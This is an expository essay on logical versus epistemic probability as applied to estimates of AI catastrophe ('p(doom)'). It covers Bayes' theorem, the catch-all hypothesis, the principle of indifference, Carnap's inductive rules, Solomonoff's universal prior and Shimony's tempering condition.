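# Logical and epistemic probability in estimating AI catastrophe when the possibilities cannot all be listed

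## What logical and epistemic probability are

A catastrophe estimate, often called p(doom) for "probability of doom", is a stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a specified very large harm, such as human extinction, by a stated date. Philosophers of probability interpret such numbers in different ways, two of which concern the support that evidence gives a hypothesis. Logical probability is how strongly the evidence supports the hypothesis by correct standards, as judged by a reasoner who misses none of the logical implications. Epistemic probability is how strong that support appears to someone who has limited reasoning ability and has thought of only some of the hypotheses. The two can differ widely when nobody has described some of the possibilities, which is plausibly true of the future of AI.

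In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the alignment-science lead at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and gave a personal figure of more than 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Unlike many such figures, his specifies an outcome and a period. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, has given a figure between 10% and 20%, but also told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what a sensible estimate would look like. It would need a clear event and a deadline, but it would also have to be an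 estimate of some quantity, and it is less obvious what that quantity is here.

### Chance, frequency and support

In *Evidence*, the philosopher Richard Swinburne (2011) begins by distinguishing three basic kinds of probability: physical, statistical and inductive.

Physical probability measures how strongly prior causes push the world towards an event. In *Bayes's Theorem*, Swinburne (2002) gives the example of a carbon-14 atom, which has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 5,600 years because the whole present state of the world leaves it equally disposed to decay or not. He adds that most people take the physical probability of almost any large-scale event to be very close to 0 or 1. If that holds for the fate of humanity, the physical probability of extinction from AI by 2036 may already be close to 0 or 1, and a figure like 10% would misstate it. Human decisions may be less settled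 in advance than that. Either way, nobody who offers a catastrophe estimate has measured its physical probability.

Statistical probability is the proportion of one type of event within a class of events. It requires a class and an understanding of what may vary within it. In Swinburne's example, coin tosses in a deterministic world that share exactly the same angle, height, momentum and air currents all land the same way, so the proportion of heads is 1 or 0. We get the familiar 1/2 only because we let those conditions vary as they usually do. Extinction by AI has no reference class, meaning no set of earlier cases from which to take a frequency. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises this objection to estimates based on past cases.

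The remaining kind is inductive probability, the extent to which one proposition makes another likely to be true. On this reading, Hubinger's figure concerns how strongly what people knew about AI in September 2026 supports the hypothesis that AI kills everyone within ten years. That evidence may be thin, and Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes experts relying on their best guesses because there is little empirical evidence. Thin evidence can still support a hypothesis to some degree, but the standard that determines the degree is in dispute, and Swinburne distinguishes three such standards.

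Subjective probability follows whatever standards a particular person or group has. It need only be coherent, meaning that it obeys the rules of probability. The usual defence of this requirement is a betting argument. Someone who gives each horse in a two-horse race a 2/3 chance of winning will accept a £2 bet on each at odds of 1 to 2. One bet then wins £1 and the other loses £2, so the bettor loses £1 whichever horse wins. Coherence rules out this mistake but very little else. Swinburne notes that a person who has watched the sun rise innumerable times may coherently give a probability of 0.99 to its never rising again.

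A logical probability is the value that a logically omniscient being would assign by following correct standards and seeing all their consequences. The modern idea comes from John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). James Franklin, in *The Science of Conjecture* (2015), describes it as an objective logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, such as that between the evidence before a court and the defendant's guilt.

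Swinburne defines epistemic probability as logical probability so far as it can be determined in a limited number of inferential steps under given rules of inference. His example is Goldbach's conjecture, the claim (unproved when he wrote) that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Its logical probability on the axioms of arithmetic is 1 or 0, because the axioms entail either the conjecture or its negation. But if it had held for the first trillion numbers, and a brilliant and otherwise truthful mathematician claimed to have proved it, the conjecture would in some objective sense be probable but not certain. Probability in this sense is relative to the reasoners' abilities, and each combination of inference rules and step limit gives a different version of it.

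The choice between these standards changes what a disagreement is about. Scribner reports a figure of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, against Hinton's 10% to 20%. We will assume, generously, that both have the same event, date and evidence in mind. As subjective probabilities, the two figures do not conflict, since each correctly reports one person's state of mind. As logical probabilities, at most one can be right. As epistemic probabilities, both could be right if one person has followed the argument further than the other, or if they are considering different hypotheses.

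Many philosophers doubt that logical probability exists outside simple cases. Frank Ramsey objected to Keynes that nobody can discern a degree of support between the propositions "a is red" and "b is red". Swinburne replies by comparing general relativity with a rival theory on which general relativity holds until tomorrow, when the galaxies reach a certain average distance apart and gravity turns into universal repulsion. Both theories fit all the data so far, so without objective standards, he argues, preferring the first is mere taste. This is a good argument that some comparisons are objective, but it is little help in finding a percentage. On Swinburne's account, a logical probability may be no more exact than "very improbable" or "greater than that one".

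### Ptolemy and the theory nobody had worked out

With Goldbach's conjecture the reasoner lacks a proof, but for AI it is more worrying when the reasoner lacks a hypothesis. Swinburne discusses an example of this in *Epistemic Justification* (2001). In Ptolemy's astronomy, the Earth stays still and each planet moves round a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre moves round a larger circle. This system fitted the evidence Greek astronomers had, and they had no developed rival that did better. Swinburne allows that the system was epistemically probable on their evidence but denies that it was logically probable, so he holds that they were justified only in a weak sense.

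He counts simplicity among the standards of correct support, so of two theories that yield the same data and claim equally much, the simpler one is more probable. Later astronomers found a simpler theory that yields the Greeks' data. Its simplicity and the fact that it yields the data are matters of its content, and they were true before anyone had worked the theory out. Since logical probability depends on content alone, the existence of this rival, he writes, "entails that their evidence did not make Ptolemy's theory logically probable". On this view, failing to think of a theory is another way of failing to see what follows from what.

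McGrew, in a review of *Epistemic Justification*, rejects this consequence. Adding the Greeks' background beliefs to their evidence does not avoid it. Ptolemy and his readers shared an Aristotelian theory of motion on which a still Earth made sense, but a better theory of motion, also unknown to them, undercuts that belief in the same way. Modern astronomy then seems to be discoverable by reasoning alone. Swinburne accepts this, but McGrew takes it as a sign that something is wrong with the concept. He argues that it is reasonable to define logical probability by the true relations between evidence and the theories people have articulated, but that it is another matter to build in omniscience about the catch-all, which covers every unstated theory. With that omniscience built in, the logical probability of almost any scientific theory, including today's best, should be expected to lie near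 0 or 1, while the probabilities that people can actually assess lie nowhere near either end.

Swinburne makes a point that could serve as a reply to McGrew, though he does not direct it at McGrew. He observes that for any finite body of data, infinitely many incompatible hypotheses yield the data with probability 1, just as infinitely many curves pass through a finite set of points. A logically omniscient reasoner would see all of these hypotheses and still not know which was true. Suppose three incompatible theories each yield the data with certainty, every other theory fails, and the three have prior probabilities, based on their simplicity, in the ratio 4 to 3 to 1. Their probabilities given the data are then 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8, none of them extreme. Seeing every theory lowers the probability of Ptolemy's theory, because a much simpler theory beats it, but need not raise the most probable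 theory's probability to 1.

McGrew's claim about extremes holds only where one theory is far simpler than every rival that fits. His doubts about simplicity itself are harder to answer. Kepler's astronomy has fewer laws than Copernicus's, but the equation of an ellipse is more complex than that of a circle, and Swinburne concedes that it was not obvious in the seventeenth century which theory was simpler overall. McGrew finds no argument that there is always a fact about which theory is simpler when one kind of simplicity conflicts with another. Without such a fact, the ratio of 4 to 3 to 1 has no basis, and the omniscient reasoner has no number to report. Swinburne's advice for close contests is to collect fresh data on which the theories disagree, which works well for planets but is less useful where the decisive observation would be the catastrophe itself.

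An analyst in 2026 who has listed half a dozen ways for AI to go wrong is in much the same position as the Greek astronomers. If the analyst reasons well and arrives at a 10% probability of extinction by 2036, the epistemic probability may be 10% while the logical probability is 0.1% or 95%, because of some consideration that nobody has yet formulated. The logical probability need not be extreme, since extinction by 2036 is a prediction rather than a theory, and even a theory that was certain could leave the probability at 10% if chance played a part in the theory. Nobody can check one number against the other. For practical purposes, then, a catastrophe estimate can only be an epistemic probability, and it is incomplete unless the estimator describes which hypotheses they considered.

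### Bayes' theorem, with an urn

The rule that connects probabilities before and after a piece of evidence comes from an essay by Thomas Bayes, which Richard Price presented to the Royal Society in 1763. It takes one line to derive. Write P(H | E) for the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E. The probability that both are true is P(E) × P(H | E), and it is equally P(H) × P(E | H). Set the two products equal and divide by P(E):

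P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis H before one considers the evidence E. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. A prior can already reflect earlier evidence. Swinburne calls the line between new and background evidence arbitrary, and last year's conclusion can be this year's prior.

Climenhaga (2023), in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, supplies a convenient example. Someone has chosen an urn by the flip of a coin. Urn A holds two black balls and one white; urn B holds one black and two white. A man named Clark draws a ball from the chosen urn, and it is white. How probable is it that he has urn A? The prior is 1/2 for each urn, and the likelihood of white is 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. Prior times likelihood comes to 1/6 for "urn A and a white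 ball" and to 2/6 for "urn B and a white ball". White therefore has an overall probability of 3/6, and urn A accounts for a third of it:

P(A | white) = 1/6 ÷ 3/6 = 1/3.

The 3/6 is P(E) in the theorem, the sum of the probabilities of every way in which white could occur. The sum is correct only if A and B form a partition, meaning that they do not overlap and together cover every possibility. The coin flip guarantees this. Without it, Clark would know only that the urn holds three balls, each black or white, so the balls might be all black or all white. To restore the partition, he would have to add a third case, "neither A nor B". This is the remainder hypothesis, the claim that none of the listed hypotheses is true, which the literature calls the catch-all.

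In the urn example, the remainder causes no problem because Clark can split it into two definite compositions, one that makes drawing white impossible and one that makes it certain. Suppose instead that the listed hypotheses describe ways advanced AI might develop, and the remainder is "some other way". Nobody can split that into definite hypotheses. It has no obvious prior or likelihood, and P(E) depends on both, so the gap affects the probability of every hypothesis on the list.

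The theorem also does not fully fit epistemic probability. The standard axioms give probability 1 to anything the evidence entails. Logical probability satisfies this by definition, but epistemic probability can violate it because it was meant to allow for entailments that people miss, as with Goldbach's conjecture. This hardly matters in the two-urn case, where Clark can see everything that follows from the evidence. But an estimator who applies the theorem to a long argument about AI is treating limited reasoning as if it were complete.

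### Three senses of "unenumerable"

The hypothesis space is the set of all hypotheses over which one would spread probability. It is "unenumerable" if nobody can fully list it, and three different obstacles can make it so.

The simplest obstacle to listing every possibility is that nobody has worked them all out. The Greeks' list of planetary theories, for example, was short because nobody had worked out the others. This obstacle depends on who is making the list and when, and it can arise even when the full list is finite and quite short.

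In the theory of computation, "cannot all be listed" has a stricter sense, which is that no computer program could print the list, even with unlimited time. Suppose a program prints a list of rules, each of which gives a yes-or-no prediction for every future day. A new rule can predict, for day n, the opposite of what the nth rule on the list predicts for that day. A computer can follow this new rule, and it always gives an answer, but it differs from every rule on the list in at least one prediction. The list is therefore incomplete, and the same construction shows that any other list of this kind is too. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which weights each computable hypothesis by the length of the programs that produce it, avoids this problem by also admitting programs that may never give an answer.

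The remaining sense concerns size. If a space holds infinitely many hypotheses, they cannot all have the same probability. If each has the same positive probability, the total passes 1 after finitely many of them. If each has probability zero, the total is zero under countable additivity, the usual rule for adding up an infinite series of cases. Swinburne notes that this rule leads to contradiction in some infinite cases unless one allows infinitesimal probabilities. The more common solution is to assign unequal probabilities, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1 but require a reason for putting some hypotheses ahead of others. Equal probabilities fail even when an infinite space is easy to list, as with the whole numbers, which a program can print one after another forever.

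The practical obstacle certainly applies to AI. Whether the other two do depends on how finely one describes the hypotheses. "Extinction from AI by 2036" and "no extinction from AI by 2036" form a partition with two members, which are easy to list. It is harder to list the accounts of how AI develops and what people do about it, which connect the evidence to either outcome.

### Clashing uses of the words

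Swinburne regrets that this part of philosophy has no standard terminology, and his own usage has changed. His 2002 essay uses "epistemic" for evidential probability in general, whether the standards are objective or personal. In other fields the two terms can nearly swap meanings. Risk analysts contrast epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, with the randomness of the process itself. Uncertainty about a fair die is random before the roll and epistemic afterwards, while the die is still under the cup. Some writers on AI alignment use "logical uncertainty" for doubt about mathematical statements that nobody has proved. In Swinburne's terms this doubt is a matter of epistemic probability, because his logical probability allows such statements only the values 0 and 1.

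| Where the word occurs | Word | Meaning there | Nearest term in Swinburne's 2011 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climenhaga | epistemic probability | mind-independent degree of support | logical |
| Swinburne in 2002 | epistemic probability | any probability on evidence | inductive |
| Risk analysis | epistemic uncertainty | uncertainty from lack of knowledge | none exactly |
| Some alignment writing | logical uncertainty | doubt about unproved mathematics | epistemic |
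| *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* | inductive estimation | extrapolation from past cases | statistical |

Climenhaga supports this usage with an argument that applies directly to anyone who thinks of hypotheses after seeing the evidence. Suppose Clark draws the white ball first and only afterwards learns about the coin flip and the two urns. The correct answer is plainly still 1/3. But the likelihoods that produce it, 1/3 and 2/3, cannot be Clark's current degrees of belief. He is already certain that the ball was white, so both likelihoods would be 1 and the theorem would give 1/2, which is wrong. They cannot be his earlier degrees of belief either, because he had never considered urn A or urn B and had no beliefs about them.

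A defender of degrees of belief may appeal to the beliefs that Clark should have had when he first began to think. Climenhaga answers with Ernest, who came out of such an urn as a newborn, holding a white ball, before he had any degrees of belief. The defender may then appeal to the beliefs of an ideal reasoner. Climenhaga answers with Conrad, who learns that conscious life would arise only if the ball drawn at the beginning of the universe was white. Every reasoner is conscious, so every reasoner has this evidence from the outset. In each case the correct answer is still 1/3. Climenhaga concludes that the numbers in the theorem measure a relation between propositions, which holds regardless of when, or whether, anyone learns them.

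One possible solution is to imagine a reasoner with ideal judgement and no evidence, not even of its own existence. Climenhaga objects that this requires strong assumptions about what such a being could think, and the objection seems fair. At the least, the urn example shows that a likelihood cannot be current confidence in the evidence. If a researcher devises a new account of how AI systems acquire goals in 2026, and then asks how well it predicts experiments published in 2025, they have to judge the likelihood as though the results were still unknown.

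The argument is less useful for assigning numerical probabilities. Climenhaga leaves open whether degrees of support are always precise, or even unique, and the urn examples give exact values because the contents of the urns are known.

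## Fixing the prior by a rule

In the urn example, a coin flip fixed the prior at 1/2 for everyone who knew about it. Nobody knows of a comparable chance process that determines the future of AI. But if evidence supports hypotheses to some correct degree, there should be a correct prior for AI as well, and a rule might identify it. Such a rule would take a description of the possibilities and give everyone the same prior. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, examines the main proposals and finds that none works without assumptions that the rule cannot supply. An estimator who uses one of these rules also makes its assumptions, often without noticing, so it matters where they enter.

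### Equal shares

The oldest rule gives every alternative the same probability when there is no known reason to favour one of them. Psillos and Stergiou (2024), in *Probability and Induction*, trace the idea to Leibniz and Bernoulli. Laplace later defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones, and in 1921 Keynes named the rule the principle of indifference. The rule works well for dice and cards, where the alternatives are alike in every respect that matters.

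The principle of indifference can give inconsistent probabilities when the same possibilities can be divided in more than one way. Suppose a book has a cover of unknown colour. There is no reason to think it red rather than not red, so the probability of red is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for black and 1/2 for blue, and the three already add up to 3/2. Keynes therefore allowed the principle only for a finite number of alternatives that do not split any further, which rules out "not red" because it splits into black, blue and the rest. *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a set of University of Pittsburgh course notes, presents using the finest division as a solution that only initially appears to work. A continuous quantity, for example, has no finest division. Keynes proposed cutting a line into a finite number of short segments and treating each as indivisible, but Psillos and Stergiou object that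 nothing determines how many segments there should be.

Nothing determines which line to cut, either. Richard von Mises showed this in 1928 with a puzzle about wine and water, which works as follows in a later version. A glass holds only wine and water, and the ratio of wine to water is somewhere between 1/3 and 3. How probable is it that the ratio is at most 2? If every value of the ratio is equally probable, the answer is the share of the range that lies below 2:

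(2 − 1/3) / (3 − 1/3) = 5/8.

But the ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/3 and 3, and we are just as ignorant about it. The wine-to-water ratio is at most 2 exactly when the water-to-wine ratio is at least 1/2. With equal shares over the second ratio, the probability is

(3 − 1/2) / (3 − 1/3) = 15/16.

The answers differ, even though the event and the ignorance are the same, because taking a reciprocal stretches some parts of the range and squeezes others. Wine-to-water ratios from 2 to 3 fill 3/8 of the first range, but the matching water-to-wine ratios, from 1/3 to 1/2, fill only 1/16 of the second.

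One proposed solution is to give equal shares to the fraction of the liquid that is wine, which runs from 1/4 to 3/4. A ratio of 2 corresponds to a fraction of 2/3, so the answer is 5/6. Another is to use the logarithm of the ratio, which treats the two ratios alike and gives about 0.82. Both solutions are sensible, but they give different answers. *Probabilities as Measures of Information* objects, from a physicist's point of view, that von Mises did not specify which attribute of the liquids expressed their concentrations, and that a referee would ask what he had measured. Burock (2005), in *Indifference, Sample Space, and the Wine/Water Paradox*, adds further solutions and argues that it is meaningless to consider a probability apart from the sample space, the set of outcomes over which it is defined. That seems right, but it means that the principle cannot be applied without a sample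 space, which ignorance does not provide.

The same problem arises in forecasting AI. Suppose an estimator knows only that developers will need between 2 and 10 years to build a certain dangerous system, and wants the probability that they finish within 4. Equal shares over the number of years give 2/8, or 1/4. Equal shares over the speed of the work, which ranges from a tenth to a half of the project per year, give 5/8. Few people would notice that they had made a choice between years and speeds. (Counting arguments about AI goals, which infer danger from the large number of dangerous goals, also need a way of counting.)

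Edwin Jaynes and others have tried to remove the choice by asking which redescriptions leave the problem unchanged. In Eagle's example, a factory makes cubes with edges between 1 and 3 centimetres, and the question is how probable an edge of at least 2 is. Spreading probability evenly over edge length, face area or volume gives 1/2, 5/8 or 19/26 respectively. If a change of scale should make no difference, probability should be spread evenly over the logarithm instead, and all three descriptions then give about 0.37. Eagle points out that one must already know something about the problem to say which changes should make no difference, so the resulting prior does not express pure ignorance. A related proposal, maximum entropy, picks the most evenly spread distribution consistent with the evidence. Without any evidence, it gives equal probability to each case someone has listed.

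*The Principles of Probability* (2025) explains that the principle has no rigorous formulation in measure theory, the standard mathematical framework for probability, so measure theory alone cannot separate the principle's valid uses from its invalid ones. The book gives a precise version within inductive logic, where it generalises a basic principle of deductive logic. This version is valuable for problems with known symmetries, but most of the work for an estimator deciding how to divide up the future is finding those symmetries.

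### Carnap's rules

Even when everyone agrees on the cases, giving them equal probabilities can make it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose developers have released 20 generations of AI systems without a catastrophe, and that people would survive such a catastrophe, so it could happen more than once. Each release is either safe or catastrophic, so 21 releases have 2²¹ possible histories. If all these histories are equally probable, the two that begin with 20 safe releases remain equally probable, and the chance of catastrophe on the next release is 1/2, the same as it would be with no record at all.

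Rudolf Carnap, who spent much of his later career on inductive logic, avoided this by applying equal shares in two stages. He gave the same probability to each possible number of catastrophes and then divided it equally among the orders in which they could occur. With three releases there may be 0, 1, 2 or 3 catastrophes, and each number gets 1/4. There is only one way to have no catastrophes, so that history keeps the whole 1/4. One catastrophe can come first, second or third, so each of those histories gets 1/12. After two safe releases, only "safe, safe, safe" and "safe, safe, catastrophe" remain, and the chance of a catastrophe next is

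(1/12) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 1/4.

The record now counts for something. In 1952 Carnap extended the method to a whole family of rules. Suppose that each trial falls into one of k categories and that n_i of the first n trials fell into category i. The probability that the next trial falls into category i is then

(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ).

Here λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the prior relative to the record. It acts like λ imaginary trials, spread evenly over the k categories and added to the real ones. With λ = 0 the estimate is the observed frequency, so after a single safe release the rule would give probability 1 to the next release being safe. As λ grows without limit, the estimate approaches 1/k whatever the record. Setting λ = k adds one imaginary trial per category, which with two categories gives Laplace's rule of succession, (n_i + 1)/(n + 2).

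After 20 safe releases, the rule of succession puts the chance of catastrophe on the next release at 1/22, about 4.5%. A second estimator uses five categories: two safe outcomes and three catastrophes, caused by accident, by misuse and by a system acting against its developers. With λ = k = 5, each catastrophic category gets 1/25, so the chance of some catastrophe is 3/25, or 12%. Both estimates use the same 20 releases and differ only because the second divides the possible outcomes into more categories.

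| Categories | λ | Chance of catastrophe before any release | Chance after 20 safe releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, of which 1 catastrophic | 2 | 1/2 | 1/22 (4.5%) |
| 5, of which 3 catastrophic | 5 | 3/5 | 3/25 (12%) |
| 5, of which 3 catastrophic | 2 | 3/5 | 3/55 (5.5%) |
| 100, of which 50 catastrophic | 100 | 1/2 | 5/12 (42%) |

Going from two categories to five raises the initial share of catastrophe from 1/2 to 3/5. This matters little here, since five categories give 5.5% when λ is held at 2. Most of the difference comes from setting λ equal to k, because each new category then adds another imaginary trial. With 100 categories there are 100 imaginary trials against 20 real ones, so the safe record has little effect on the estimate. An analyst who carefully divided the future into thousands of cases would learn almost nothing from experience.

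Carnap knew that his values depended on the language. In an example that Psillos and Stergiou report, a language has two basic predicates, "bright" and "hot", and adding "hard" changes the probabilities of hypotheses about things the language could already describe. Carnap first required the language to be complete, that is, able to express every qualitative attribute in its domain. No one has such a language for the ways AI could develop. He later required instead that adding families of predicates leave the values unchanged. That deals with irrelevant additions such as "hard", but an estimator who divides catastrophe into three kinds is refining a family already in use, which still changes k. Some statisticians instead replace the single value with an interval that does not depend on the number of categories.

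The choice of λ is also open, and Carnap did not think that logic could settle it. He compared an inductive method to a saw or an automobile, which its owner may exchange for another that does the job better. Treating a method this way means giving up on one prior for everyone. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach objected that if we judge by experience whether a value of λ is adequate, we also have to justify our standard of adequacy.

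No choice of k or λ removes the problem Nelson Goodman raised with the word "grue", which he invented for things that are green and examined before some date, or blue and not examined before it. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so a rule based only on the form of the sentences supports "the next emerald is green" and "the next emerald is grue" equally. After the date, these predictions conflict. Eagle observes that banning all predicates that mention dates or observation would go too far, since some things do change when people observe them and some data series do have breaks. Such a ban would be awkward for AI, because many people who worry about AI believe something like "safe until systems reach a certain level of capability, and catastrophic after that", which has much the same structure as grue.

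### The universal prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed a rule in 1964 that needs no list of categories. It starts by encoding all observations as a string of 0s and 1s and by choosing a reference machine, a general-purpose computer that reads a program in binary and prints a string. The prior probability of a string x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over every minimal program p whose output begins with x.

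"Minimal" means that no shorter opening segment of p already produces x. The weight 2^(−length) is the chance of writing p by flipping a fair coin for each bit. If the only minimal programs for x had lengths of 3, 5 and 5 bits, M(x) would be 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16. M(x) is therefore roughly the chance that the machine prints x when fed random bits. The probability that the next observation after x is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), the prior of the longer string divided by the prior of the string so far.

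Short programs dominate the sum, so the rule gives more probability to strings with a simple pattern. Eagle uses the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 to show the advantage over Carnap. The sequence contains five 0s and four 1s, so the rule of succession gives 6/11 to another 0. A reader sees the alternation and expects a 1. The universal prior would also give a 1 the higher probability, on any machine that can express "alternate" briefly.

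The prior appeals to someone estimating catastrophe because it already gives every computable hypothesis a positive weight, including those nobody has thought of. Unlisted possibilities therefore need no separate probability, except for hypotheses that no computer could simulate. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) hold that the prior can deal with arbitrary inductive problems, and that one can argue that Solomonoff solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. They compare its role in induction to that of set theory in mathematics.

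The claim rests on a theorem that Sterkenburg (2026) proves in a few lines in *Solomonoff Induction*. A prediction's log loss is the negative logarithm (to base 2) of the probability it gave to what then happened. A forecaster who gave probability 1/2 loses 1 bit, and one who gave 1/4 loses 2. If a weighted mixture of many forecasters gives one of them weight w, then the probability the mixture gives to any sequence is at least w times the probability that forecaster gives it. So the mixture's total loss exceeds that forecaster's by at most −log₂ w. If the weight is 1/1024, the excess is at most 10 bits, for any sequence of any length. Since the universal prior is a mixture of this kind over all computable forecasters, it does nearly as well in the long run as the best of them.

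Nobody can calculate M(x) exactly, though, because that would require knowing which programs eventually print x. A program that has printed nothing after a million steps may print x on the next step or may run forever, and no general procedure can determine which. Running all the programs side by side and adding each one's weight when it prints x gives a total that climbs towards M(x), but nobody can tell how much is still missing. Predictions are even harder to approximate, because each is a ratio of two such totals and can rise or fall as they grow. An estimator who stopped the programs after a year would have a provisional figure and an unlisted remainder of unknown size, much as they did at the start.

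No computable rule can learn every computable pattern, as Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 in a criticism of Carnap. Suppose a computable rule gives, for any string so far, the probability that the next digit is 1. We can construct a sequence that starts with 0, where each later digit is 1 if the rule's probability for a 1 is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. This sequence is computable because the rule is. After the first digit, the rule never gives the correct next digit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least 1 bit per step. A program that generates the sequence has no loss, so the rule's disadvantage grows without limit and it fails to learn the pattern.

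The construction is like the one that defeats any list of predictive rules, but the sequence it produces need not be contrived. After an initial 0, Laplace's rule of succession gives 1/3 to a 1, so the next digit is 1. With one of each, it gives 1/2, so the next digit is 0. It then gives 2/5, so the next digit is 1. Continuing this way produces the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, which defeats the rule forever. A more sophisticated rule would take a more complicated sequence to defeat, but such a sequence always exists. Sterkenburg concludes that universality and computability cannot both be achieved, and that Solomonoff's definition should not count as coming close.

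### The choice of machine

The formula also depends on the reference machine. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and each general-purpose machine has its own language. Defenders point out that any such machine can imitate any other once it has a translation program. If the translation program is 20 bits long in each direction, every program for one machine has an equivalent at most 20 bits longer for the other. The probabilities that the two machines assign to a string can then differ by at most a fixed factor of 2²⁰, though that is still 1,048,576.

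Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, contrasts "natural" machines with "gruesome" ones. On a natural machine, the shortest program for endless 0s is shorter than any program for ten 0s followed by endless 1s. On a gruesome machine, the shortest program for ten 0s followed by endless 1s is shorter than any program for endless 0s. After ten 0s, users of the two machines expect different things, and Solomonoff prediction gives no reason to prefer the natural machine. The same problem arises for AI if each 0 stands for a safe release. Suppose one machine gives odds of 1,000 to 1 for "always safe" over "safe until a threshold, then catastrophic". If translating between machines can add 20 bits to a program's length, another machine could give odds of about 1,050 to 1 for the threshold hypothesis. If these were the only two hypotheses, the probability of eventual catastrophe would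 be about 0.1% on one machine and 99.9% on the other.

20 bits is not an upper limit in general. Sterkenburg notes that for any given sequence, one can choose two machines that assign it probabilities differing by any ratio. He also shows that choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing the weights for a mixture directly, as long as the weights are computable. The universal prior thus leaves its user almost as free as someone who assigns personal probabilities to the same hypotheses. The main restriction is that every hypothesis must get some weight.

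The defenders reply that the difference disappears with enough data. A theorem supports this. If two priors give probability zero to exactly the same events, then each gives probability one to their predictions converging as both are updated on the same data. Priors from different reference machines satisfy the condition. However, the theorem doesn't specify how long convergence takes, which depends on how sharply the evidence separates the hypotheses.

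Each safe release is 1/0.9 times as probable under "always safe" as under "a 10% chance of catastrophe on every release", so the 20 safe releases shift the odds toward "always safe" by a factor of about 8. Offsetting a factor of 2²⁰ would take 132 safe releases. Until systems reach the threshold, the threshold hypothesis gives safe releases the same probability as "always safe" does, so they do not change the odds set by the choice of machine. Only evidence of another kind, such as an understanding of how the systems work, could change those odds.

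A defender can fairly answer that the string should contain everything people have recorded, not just 20 releases, and that a 20-bit handicap is trivial against that much evidence. This is a strong reply for ordinary prediction, but the theorem about log loss limits only the total loss, not when it occurs. Suppose a prior puts weight 2⁻²⁰ on the threshold hypothesis and the rest on "always safe". It predicts every safe release almost perfectly, then gives catastrophe a probability of about one in a million on the release that crosses the threshold. Its total loss is 20 bits, which is within the theorem's limit and counts as excellent performance over the whole sequence.

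Using a computable approximation makes convergence harder still. Defenders answer the worry about the choice of machine by appealing to convergence, and the worry about computability by appealing to approximations, but Neth points out that these two replies conflict. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then they fail the condition for the convergence theorem. Neth uses a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart to show that such priors may even move towards maximal disagreement when updated on the same evidence. One could admit only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but this would build in an assumption about the world that the universal prior was meant to avoid.

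### What remains of the rules

None of this shows that logical probability does not exist. Eagle notes that some philosophers think there is a uniquely rational response to any body of evidence, but that it is not generally available to us. He himself thinks substantive assumptions about priors are unavoidable, and the three rules support his view for practical estimates. We can still take from them some requirements that anyone's prior should meet.

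A prior must give an event the same probability however the event is described. An estimator can test this by restating the question, for example by converting years into speeds, and checking whether the answer changes. Dividing a category should likewise leave its total probability unchanged. If catastrophe had a probability of 4.5% as a single category, then the probabilities of accident, misuse and the other subcategories must add up to 4.5%, unless thinking about them has revealed a reason to raise the total. Equal shares are appropriate when the alternatives have a known symmetry, as the faces of a die do, but not merely because the estimator knows of no reason to favor one.

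The universal prior adds the requirement that any hypothesis that might turn out to be true, even one that is hard to list, get some positive weight. So must the remainder, because a hypothesis with probability zero stays at zero whatever evidence arrives. By the theorem about mixtures, each halving of a hypothesis's weight can increase the loss by up to 1 bit if that hypothesis is the right one. When the weights are unequal, as they must be over an infinite space, the estimator must give a reason for the order. These requirements rule out many priors, but an estimator who starts with a 1% probability of catastrophe and another who starts with 60% can both satisfy all of them.

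## Setting a prior over the hypotheses one can state

An estimator who has given up on finding a rule for every possible hypothesis can instead list the hypotheses that people take seriously, divide most of the probability among them by judgement, and give the rest to the hypotheses not on the list. The physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony proposed this approach in a 1970 essay, *Scientific Inference*. It works well for comparing the listed hypotheses, but a catastrophe estimate also depends on how well the unlisted hypotheses explain the evidence, which nobody knows.

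### Shimony's proposal

Shimony's main rule, the "tempering condition" explained in *Vindication*, is that a seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough for people to be able to accept it by the end of an investigation. A hypothesis with a prior of 1% reaches even odds once the evidence is 99 times as probable on it as on its rivals taken together. If the prior is one in a billion, the evidence must be about a billion times as probable, and few investigations could supply evidence that strong.

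Shimony credits Harold Jeffreys with first stating this condition, in 1939. The wider idea is to reason from a limited list of hypotheses and extend it as people propose new ones. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) reports that Shimony traced this idea to Putnam and, in a more veiled form, to Jeffreys. Putnam's argument about the limits of computable rules is a good reason to let people add hypotheses later.

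Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* also summarises Shimony's advice on how large the priors should be. Science has made progress for centuries, so hypotheses that serious scientists advance have some chance of success and should not get priors near zero. But science is difficult, and the theory that eventually won was often one that nobody had thought of at the start. The listed hypotheses should therefore get fairly low priors and the remainder a fairly high one.

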